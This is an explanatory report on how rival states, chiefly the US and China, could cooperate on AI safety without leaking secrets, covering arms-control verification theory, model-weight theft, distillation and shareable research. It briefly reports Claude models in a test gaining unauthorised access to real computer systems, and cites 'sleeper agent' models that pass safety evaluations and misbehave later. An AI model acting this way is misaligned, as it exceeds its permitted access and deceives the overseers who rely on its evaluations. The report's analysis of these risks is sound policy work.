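# Secrecy and information security when rival states cooperate on AI safety

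## Why is it hard for rival states to cooperate on AI safety without exposing secrets?

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended, and to detect and limit the harm they can do. Governments that compete over AI have a stake in one another's success at it, because some of the harm from one country's mistakes would reach others, even those that had avoided such mistakes themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main dangers: weapons of mass destruction could become easier to build, unreliable systems could fail in high-stakes uses, and people could lose control of very capable systems.

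Any global approach to AI safety depends on the United States and China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and each has grown more sceptical of the other's AI strategy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay saying that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". The same essay urged Washington to keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips, and China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering". Amodei's two positions are compatible because the systems most likely to cause shared harm also bring money and military advantage. It is hard to help a rival make these systems safe, or to check that it has, without exposing information that one side would rather keep private.

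### From a phone call to a shared laboratory

Cooperation can mean several things, and some expose far more than others.

A warning is the least revealing form of cooperation. Governments can warn each other of serious AI incidents through a direct line called an incident channel. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A warning reveals that something went wrong and perhaps a little about what the sender's systems can do, but the sender chooses the wording.

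Published research can't be taken back once a rival has read it. Authors can leave things out, but they can't always separate safety from capability. A technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful, an effect called capability spillover.

In the next step, each side tests its own models, for example to see whether they can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and shows the other side the scores. A rival that sees the scores learns roughly how strong the models are. If it also sees the questions, it learns which dangers the testers know how to look for.

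Inspection lets outsiders look at AI development itself for verification, which means gathering evidence that another party is keeping an agreement. The party being checked is the host, and the party checking it is the inspector. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm both that the host's declared uses of large computing clusters follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Even checking the declared uses requires inspectors to establish which models, data and code actually ran. They must also do this against a capable opponent. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

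Building AI systems together exposes the most secrets. People who share an office and a codebase see everything that is written down, and they also pick up tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more cautious arrangement, in which the United States would build advanced models with its allies and rivals might at some point come in to inspect. It acknowledges that even this arrangement would need very high information security.

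People who propose international bodies for AI often point to two existing ones. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked on machines that most countries could not afford alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, which leaves open whether rivals can build something together that they can't publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how those countries declare what material they hold and where, and how inspectors then check the declarations using measurements and surveillance. It is also unclear whether an inspector could do the same job at an AI company,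 where the valuable thing is information rather than a rare, radioactive metal.

### What each side has to lose

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train a better model or train it more cheaply, may be worth more in the long run because they help with the next model as well as the present one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two competing AI powers. In its main example, the follower is six months behind, and 81% of its early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That figure depends on assumptions chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured the real share, but a leader that believed it was close to 81% would be careful about whom it let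 into its facilities.

Training data is also sensitive. A developer may have bought it at great cost or a government may have classified it, and it reveals what the developer wanted the model to be good at. Results of dangerous-capability tests are sensitive because a high score proves that the dangerous thing can be done, which may encourage a rival to try. Governments hide military uses of AI because an enemy who knows which tasks the armed forces do and don't give to a model can plan around that.

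Known weaknesses in a model are especially awkward to share. Suppose a laboratory finds a way of phrasing requests that reliably bypasses its model's safeguards. Safety researchers elsewhere would want to know about it, since their own models may have the same flaw. But the description they need to fix the flaw would be just as useful to an attacker. It is also short enough to remember, so securing the computers does little to protect it.

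### The trade-off between transparency and security

The best-known theory of this problem comes from the study of arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals seldom agree to cut military spending together, even though they could keep the same balance of power for less money. Countries spent about 2.2% of world output on their militaries in 2016. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

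Coe and Vaynman think states refuse inspections thorough enough to catch cheating because inspectors would also see things the state wants to keep secret. A team that visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how one might attack the base. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. In their view, this fear can't fully explain the difficulty, because enough inspectors in enough places would expose cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other.

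In their model, a host could secretly build a weapon, and an inspector could respond by attacking or by arming itself. The two bargain over disputed issues in repeated rounds. In any round, the host can invest in the weapon at a cost k, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the inspector detects the attempt with probability τ. This probability is low if the inspector has to rely on satellites and spies, and higher if the host gives it access. Both sides discount the next round by a factor δ, which is below 1.

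A deal has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement says that cheating must not pay:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

S is the surplus, the total the two sides gain from having a deal rather than falling back on punishment. N is what the host expects from a conflict once it has the new weapon, and P is what it gets if the inspector catches and punishes it. So the right-hand side is the host's expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the most the host can lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that the inspector finds out, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because monitoring catches the attempt first.

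The security requirement says that the inspector must not be tempted to exploit what it has seen:

1 + δE − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E is what the inspector could get by using its access to turn on the host, and C is what the host could get without a deal, by expelling the inspectors and building the weapon. The right-hand side is the total value of the disputed issues over all rounds, with each round worth 1. If E and C add up to more than this total, no division of the stakes will keep both states in the deal.

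E grows as the host opens up. The transparency requirement therefore sets a floor under openness and the security requirement sets a ceiling on it, and the two together come to

minimum monitoring needed ≤ openness ≤ maximum safe openness.

No deal is possible when verifying compliance requires more transparency than the host can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections gave the inspector no advantage, a deal would always be possible, however strong the host's temptation to cheat.

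In this example, which uses invented figures, two states consider a ban on training AI models for a certain kind of cyber weapon. With δ at 0.8, the stakes over all rounds come to 5. A secret programme costs the host 0.2 a round and has a 25% chance of success in each round. Once it has the weapon, the host could expect 4 from a conflict. With no deal, the host builds and the inspector tolerates it. According to the formulas in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman, the inspector then ends up with 3 and the host with 1.5, while the remaining 0.5 is spent on the programme.

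The host's expected gain from cheating is 0.8 × 0.25 × (4 − 1.5) − 0.2, or 0.30. Its expected loss is 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75τ) × 0.5, or 0.10 + 0.30τ. Cheating therefore has no net benefit once τ, the chance of detection, reaches two-thirds. With the same numbers, the security requirement is that E must not exceed 3.125.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection (τ) | Host's loss from cheating, against its profit | Inspector's return from exploiting access (limit 3.125) | Outcome |
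|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 0.3 | 0.19 against 0.30 | No access to exploit | No deal, because cheating pays |
| Inspectors go anywhere | 0.9 | 0.74 against 0.50 | 3.5 | No deal, because the host is too exposed |
| Inspectors get only a yes or no | 0.8 | 0.34 against 0.30 | 2.75 | Deal |

Free access easily deters cheating. (The loss and profit figures change in that row because the inspector would now punish cheating by attacking with what it has learned, which would leave the host with 0.5.) But an inspector who could get 3.5 by exploiting its access won't settle for less. That leaves the host with at most 1.5, which is less than the almost 1.9 it can expect from expelling everyone and building the weapon. The yes-or-no method catches fewer cheats than free access, but it is the only one of the three methods that both sides would agree to.

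Because checking compliance can expose secrets, much effort goes into methods that reveal less. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points to work on confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special hardware could ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy for AI. Vaynman argues that the host must also be able to confirm what an instrument collects, or it will assume the worst.

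### Where AI falls

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits. Battleships are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian, so a rival can count them without going aboard. Coe and Vaynman give cyber weapons as the opposite case. The severity also depends on what else is in the inspected building and how much the state hides in general. Inspectors will learn less that is new in a country with a free press and privately owned factories than in one where the army owns the factories.

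AI falls somewhere in the middle. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to a hypothetical agreement under which Washington and Beijing would declare every AI training run above a certain size. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is easier to monitor because it is a physical installation that draws a lot of power and needs cooling. But one cluster may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. To check whether a run stayed under the limit, a monitor might want to see the chip inventory, the network traffic and the workload itself. These could reveal how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. The monitor could also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

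The minimum level of monitoring an agreement needs may also rise over time. Gan models two powers that pause AI development while their stock of chips keeps growing. The more chips a cheating state has, the sooner its secret effort catches up with the paused frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six months two years in. As the time to respond shrinks, each side needs closer monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, while Coe and Vaynman treat that budget as trivial and count only the exposure of secrets. A real agreement would involve both, so it would probably stop being worthwhile before month 18.9.

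The trade-off between verification and secrecy matters little for milder forms of cooperation. A government that publishes a safety paper or phones in a warning still has to decide what to leave out, but it hasn't promised to refrain from anything, so there is no promise to check. The trade-off becomes serious when one side's restraint depends on proof of the other's.

### Does history bear the theory out?

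Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods: the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq between 1990 and 2003. The arms races in those periods make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the theory explains.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count, and the naval treaties contained no inspections. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors on the ground, because a country could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use. Britain refused to accept inspectors, who could have exposed its shortages. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. If France in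 particular had found out, it might have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

Iraq is a severe example of the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets. Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes by 1996, but his officials kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the security office that guarded him. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access to it. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

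Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with similar ones that succeeded. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement a few years later, after satellites had improved enough to verify compliance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is more instructive, because satellites couldn't follow missiles on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Access to a single production site worked instead, along with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

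The INF talks are the best evidence for the theory because the inspection terms changed while the rivals and the missiles stayed the same. But Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This change in political judgement about an existing secret leads to the main objection.

### The objection from politics

Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, criticizes treating arms control as a mostly technical matter because this neglects politics, including relations between the governments concerned. Daley illustrates this with an example from her earlier history of nuclear verification. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government had chosen its number based on how much doubt it could tolerate,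 rather than on a seismologist's calculation. The treaty that followed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

Weisiger (2024) observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that both sides have to want a deal before they can argue about inspections, and that leaders may not think the lack of one will hurt them much. The two sides may also want different things from a deal. Maurer (2018) finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments also negotiate to gain an advantage. A more blunt argument, published by the American think tank NIPP (2025), is that meaningful arms control is impossible, however good the monitoring, because Washington wants stability and its adversaries want to upset it.

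Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This has some merit, but "only" is too strong. A critic can say that seven and three inspections were political numbers, while a defender can say that seven was the fewest the Americans could accept and three the most the Soviets could allow. The episode fits both explanations, so it can't decide between them. In a later book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role. Upheaval inside a rival state makes its intentions less certain, and a government that had written off cooperation may then take a chance on it, provided that the monitoring is strong. It seems more believable that politics does much to decide whether two states negotiate, and that the trade-off limits what they can sign.

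With AI, fear of spying and doubt about compliance could make each other worse. Daley expects fear of spying to restrict what inspectors may see. That restriction would leave doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement would use to demand more access, and more access would revive the fear of spying. Washington and Beijing would also have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to catch, and how quickly. Engineers can say what a given method would detect, but the two governments would have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963.

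## How could cooperation leak AI secrets to a rival?

AI companies lose secrets to spies, careless staff and imitators whether or not their governments cooperate. Only the losses that cooperation adds should count against it, so it helps to know how bad the existing losses are.

### Theft without cooperation

The best-known account of how someone might steal a model's weights is by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry and listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on a company's machines, misusing staff credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are eavesdropping on networks or reaching into isolated ones; getting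 physical access to the machines; tampering with suppliers; bribing, blackmailing or planting people; and methods specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Attackers had already used most of the 38 methods against real organisations. Blocking one category does not protect a company against the others.

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop.

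| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
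| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

A company at SL5 would also inspect devices routinely and make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach this level, and that anyone trying would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operations. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said that only the small groups working directly with the weights would have to follow SL5 rules.

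Companies have since improved their defences, but not enough to keep out a determined state. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic did not expect it to stop a state-sponsored programme that specifically targeted the company. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 comparison, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and that it did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's planning went no higher than SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, put the leading companies at about SL3, with a few measures from SL4. It also reported that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, which would make a company that stayed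 at SL3 easier to steal from.

### Copying without breaking in

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. Developers often use distillation legitimately, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had collected billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They called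 distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

China rejected the accusation the next day. Its foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

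The advisory is hard to dismiss outright because it details which models the companies copied and for what purpose. Its claim about how much the copying mattered has less support. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's own figures measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and the two American models were not released until August and September. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain part of the mismatch.

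### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China was by a Google software engineer, Linwei Ding, and involved neither model weights nor hacking. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

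In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The theft convictions stood, and in September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The following month, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese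 entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case is useful mainly as evidence of the risk from insiders. Even a disorganised thief got thousands of pages out of one of the world's most experienced technology companies, because he already had permission to read them. The case is weak evidence of a Chinese state campaign, since the court found no proof of one.

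### What working together adds

Cooperation gives more people authorised access to AI secrets. Rival governments have never built frontier AI together, so how much more would leak is a matter of judgement. Companies' experience offers some guidance, because some have lost control of their models after giving outsiders access for good reasons. RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked beyond recovery. They came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had given its model to approved researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

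**Visiting staff.** A visiting scientist is invited in, whereas a spy who wants a job at an AI company has to get through hiring and then avoid suspicion. RAND's list of routes for human intelligence includes bribery, extortion and access that the organisation itself has approved. Even visitors who intend no harm could leak secrets, because their government can question them when they get home. Screening helps less than it would with ordinary employees, because background checks look for hidden ties to a foreign government, and the ties of a scientist sent by that government are already known. Strict screening could also drive away some of the host's own staff, since nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China, by one count that AI Frontiers cites.

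**Shared computers and code.** When two organisations connect their systems, an attacker can target the weaker one, and the partners can make mistakes that neither notices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in an outside organisation's test environment had left them connected to the internet. No rival was involved, but a joint testing centre would depend on this kind of arrangement. People who maintain shared code can also learn something about a model's design, because software written to test or monitor a model often has to fit the way it runs.

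**Test results.** Detailed results show a rival where a model is weak, and the testing itself can reveal more. Evaluators test a model thoroughly by sending it thousands of questions and recording the answers, which is also how a company collects data for distillation. The three American agencies advise AI companies to watch for unusually heavy use and to subtly alter their responses when they suspect distillation. A Chinese safety team testing an American model could raise the same suspicion. The company might then deliberately give it worse answers, which would make its safety findings wrong. The two sides would need to agree on a test account with known limits, and the host would have to trust the testers not to train on what they collected.

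Cooperation can leak secrets through conversation. Weights are hard to carry out of a building because they fill terabytes of storage, and a company can limit how fast data leaves. A model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND puts it, and many more employees need to know it. The same is true of much tacit knowledge. For example, a researcher discussing why a safety test behaves strangely might mention that a promising training method failed after three months of expensive work. The listener's laboratory can then skip those three months, even though no file has changed hands. A rule against discussing training methods would prevent some of these leaks, but it would also hinder the safety work, because a model's faults often come from how its developers trained it.

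A partner could also sabotage the joint work by putting something harmful into it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety evaluations by appearing harmless and misbehaved later. Two governments that relied on a jointly built monitor would both want to know that it had no deliberate blind spot. Accidental blind spots are common in software, so an innocent mistake could look like sabotage, and the partner that made it would struggle to prove otherwise.

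### China's secrets

Chinese officials also have reasons to worry about visitors. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations worldwide in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably see a joint laboratory as an easier way for the United States to continue spying on China.

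Beijing also limits what its own experts can reveal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, partly because they might give away confidential information. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have barred people from telling foreign organisations other than the product's maker about undisclosed flaws in software and network equipment. If regulators applied these rules to AI models, a Chinese researcher who found a dangerous flaw in an American model could warn the company but not an international safety institute.

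The side that is behind may have more to hide in some respects. Joint work could show how many advanced chips a Chinese company really has, or how it manages with fewer. Training data would be especially sensitive, because a company that had distilled Claude could hardly let American researchers look through it, and one that had not might still fear that they would find something to call evidence of distillation. The Ding case gives Chinese scientists another reason for caution, because a jury convicted him of espionage on evidence that the judge later found insufficient. Visiting scientists might worry that they too could be convicted over notes they took home, and that a judge might not intervene.

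### Would the rival get the secrets anyway?

One argument for cooperation says that it costs little, because rivals will steal the secrets or work them out for themselves. A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let p be the chance that a rival gets a particular secret without any cooperation, and r the chance that cooperation leaks it if the rival hasn't got it otherwise. Then

added risk = (1 − p) × r.

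As a made-up example, suppose that r, the chance that cooperation leaks the secret, is 30%. If p, the rival's chance of getting the secret anyway, is 80%, cooperation adds only 6 percentage points to the risk. If p is 20%, cooperation adds 24 points. The argument that cooperation adds little risk therefore depends on p being high, and p varies widely between secrets.

For weights that a developer has published, p is 1. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and American companies have published some of theirs. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already published. RAND saw no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. Two governments could test such models together without exposing any secret weights, although publishing weights doesn't reveal the training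 data or methods that produced them.

The argument is also fairly strong for models that a company sells access to but keeps on its own machines. Customers can see what these models do, and if the American advisory is even roughly right, distillers have already copied much of it. The argument is weaker for unreleased models, because an outsider can't distill a model that it can't question. The Cipher Brief stresses the value of these models because they include the most advanced systems and those that help with AI research. A state might still steal the weights from a company at SL3. It is hard to say how often states manage this, because many of RAND's national security experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. We therefore can't conclude that p is low from the lack of public reports, or that it is close to 1 from weak security.

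The argument that frequent theft leaves nothing to lose is weakest for know-how. Stolen weights let a thief run one model. To make the next one, the thief also needs data, computing power, training methods and people who know what to do when a training run goes wrong. Documents can supply part of this, which is why the files Ding took were valuable, though the trial did not have to establish whether anyone could build a working supercomputer from them. People learn the rest by working with those who already know it. A joint project would let them do that, so cooperation could leak the knowledge that is hardest to steal.

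The size of the American lead limits how much these leaks can matter. The Cipher Brief cited estimates in 2025 that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind. That figure is old, but the same reasoning applies to any short lead. If a rival would discover a method in eight months anyway, revealing it today speeds the rival up by at most eight months. Supporters of cooperation can fairly say that this is a small sacrifice for avoiding a disaster. Opponents can answer that a few such leaks could use up an eight-month lead. They might add that distillation mostly helps a follower catch up with what the leader has already released, while know-how could help it overtake the leader. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, seemed to be making the point about distillation when he said, on the day the advisory came out, that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

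The value of p can also fall during a long agreement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that the company must quickly and dramatically improve its protection against theft and sabotage. If companies reached SL4 or SL5, rivals would find it much harder to steal weights, and a joint project that had seemed to add almost no risk at the start would become one of the easier ways to obtain secrets. Governments would have to reconsider what they shared as their own defences improved, but they could not take back know-how that had already reached the rival.

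Frequent theft would be a stronger reason to share safety work than to relax security. RAND observes that anyone with a model's weights can abuse it with almost no restrictions or monitoring. If rivals steal each other's most capable models, they get the dangerous abilities without necessarily getting the safeguards or the knowledge of how the model fails. A government whose model has been stolen therefore gains something by helping its rival handle it safely, as long as the help doesn't also make the model much stronger.

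## Which AI safety research could rivals share?

Safety techniques differ in how much they would strengthen a rival and how much sharing them would reveal. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared these risks for four kinds of research: verification methods, shared protocols, research infrastructure, and tests of what models can do. They judged that rivals could work together more easily on verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and tests. They argued from examples without measuring the risks, and they did not estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. A favourable judgment therefore means only that the work looks fairly safe to share.

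American and Chinese scientists already do some safety research together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign author.

### What could go wrong

Capability spillover can hurt a country in more than one way. Joint safety research might advance what AI can do everywhere, including things both governments would rather nobody could do. Research across borders has advanced the whole field before, as when Microsoft's laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that made much larger neural networks practical to train. Joint research might also help one partner catch up without advancing the frontier, for instance if the leader explains a method it has used privately for a year.

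Joint safety research may also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know how it works and where it is weak. A partner could also sabotage the joint work or use shared computers for something harmful.

### Verification methods and protocols

Verification research looks for ways to prove claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used. Bucknall and colleagues favour it as an area for cooperation mainly because it tends to confirm what a developer already knows. A better way to measure a training run does not improve the resulting model. Negotiators can also agree in advance on what verification equipment may reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory but allowed their aircraft to carry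 only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

Joint work is especially useful here because both governments would have to believe the results, and neither would readily trust equipment the other had designed alone. A partner might still plant a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Hardware is the hardest part to share. Engineers who build a device to monitor a chip may need detailed knowledge of how the chip works, which governments treat as sensitive. Some proposals avoid this problem by using separate equipment that doesn't depend on the chip's design. Research is also suitable for sharing because it reveals less than inspection. Two teams could test a method on chips that anyone can buy, whereas an inspector in a working data centre would also see its security systems.

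Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps a company should take before it releases a model. They mostly record what both sides already know, and rivals can write them without access to each other's systems. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and which details a report should contain. They could also write standards for protecting model weights, much as countries have agreed on standards for cryptography while keeping their own systems secret. Even governments that accuse each other of theft have a reason to do this, because neither would want a criminal group to get hold of a powerful model. Bucknall and colleagues would keep such standards general, since a detailed one could reveal gaps in existing defences.

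But a protocol can be too general to be useful. A rule that companies must test their models "adequately" reveals no secrets, but it may not change how companies test. Governments also use standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say that China has done this with telecommunications standards, but they consider such misuse the exception.

### Infrastructure and tests

Some research infrastructure is already public, including Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which are software for testing models. An international network of government safety institutes used both in a pilot exercise. Sharing a computing cluster would be much riskier, because the chips that run safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with the machines.

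Bucknall and colleagues think shared infrastructure is unlikely to give one side a large, unnoticed advantage, because the others could see how that side used it. This is reasonable for work done on the shared cluster, but a partner could copy the software and run it on its own computers, where the others couldn't see what it was doing.

The methods used to test a model can also be used to improve it. To find out the most a model can do, testers look for prompts that bring out its best performance. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a score to aim for. Joint testing may require access to unreleased models and to the systems that run them.

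Some work on testing is safer. Rivals could study how often models produce false or biased answers, or how well tests work in different languages. They could also look for better ways to tell whether a model's training data included the test questions, which would inflate its score.

### Human feedback and weapons tests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of capability spillover. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts what people will like, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

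Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also made them far better at following ordinary instructions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Its RLHF models also made up information about half as often as GPT-3. A rival given the method only to make its models better behaved would also have made them much more useful. The safety benefit would be hard to share alone, because both benefits come from training the model to give the kind of answer people want.

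RLHF does not depend on state secrets, so a country that shares it risks losing some of its lead and little else. Sharing a test for knowledge of biological or chemical weapons would do little for a rival's AI in general, but it might help the rival's weapons scientists, because the questions could reveal classified facts. For example, government scientists testing whether a model could help an amateur produce a pathogen need to know which steps amateurs usually fail at to write good questions, and how to get past those steps to mark the answers.

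Removing the classified questions would solve the secrecy problem, but it might leave a test that any model could pass by repeating a textbook. Alternatively, each country could test its own models with its own questions and share only how it ran the test: how many attempts the model had, who marked the answers, and what help the model received. That would let the other side judge how seriously to take the result. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private.

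### Should governments avoid technical cooperation?

RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* is more cautious and suggests that "the safer bet may be avoiding cooperation on technical matters". The two countries could instead discuss how to manage risks, how to report incidents, which abilities should count as red lines, and how to run a safety institute. The United States might learn something from these talks, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing it.

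RAND gives several examples of safety work that could help a competitor. Developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of advanced chips, such as Chinese companies limited by American export controls.

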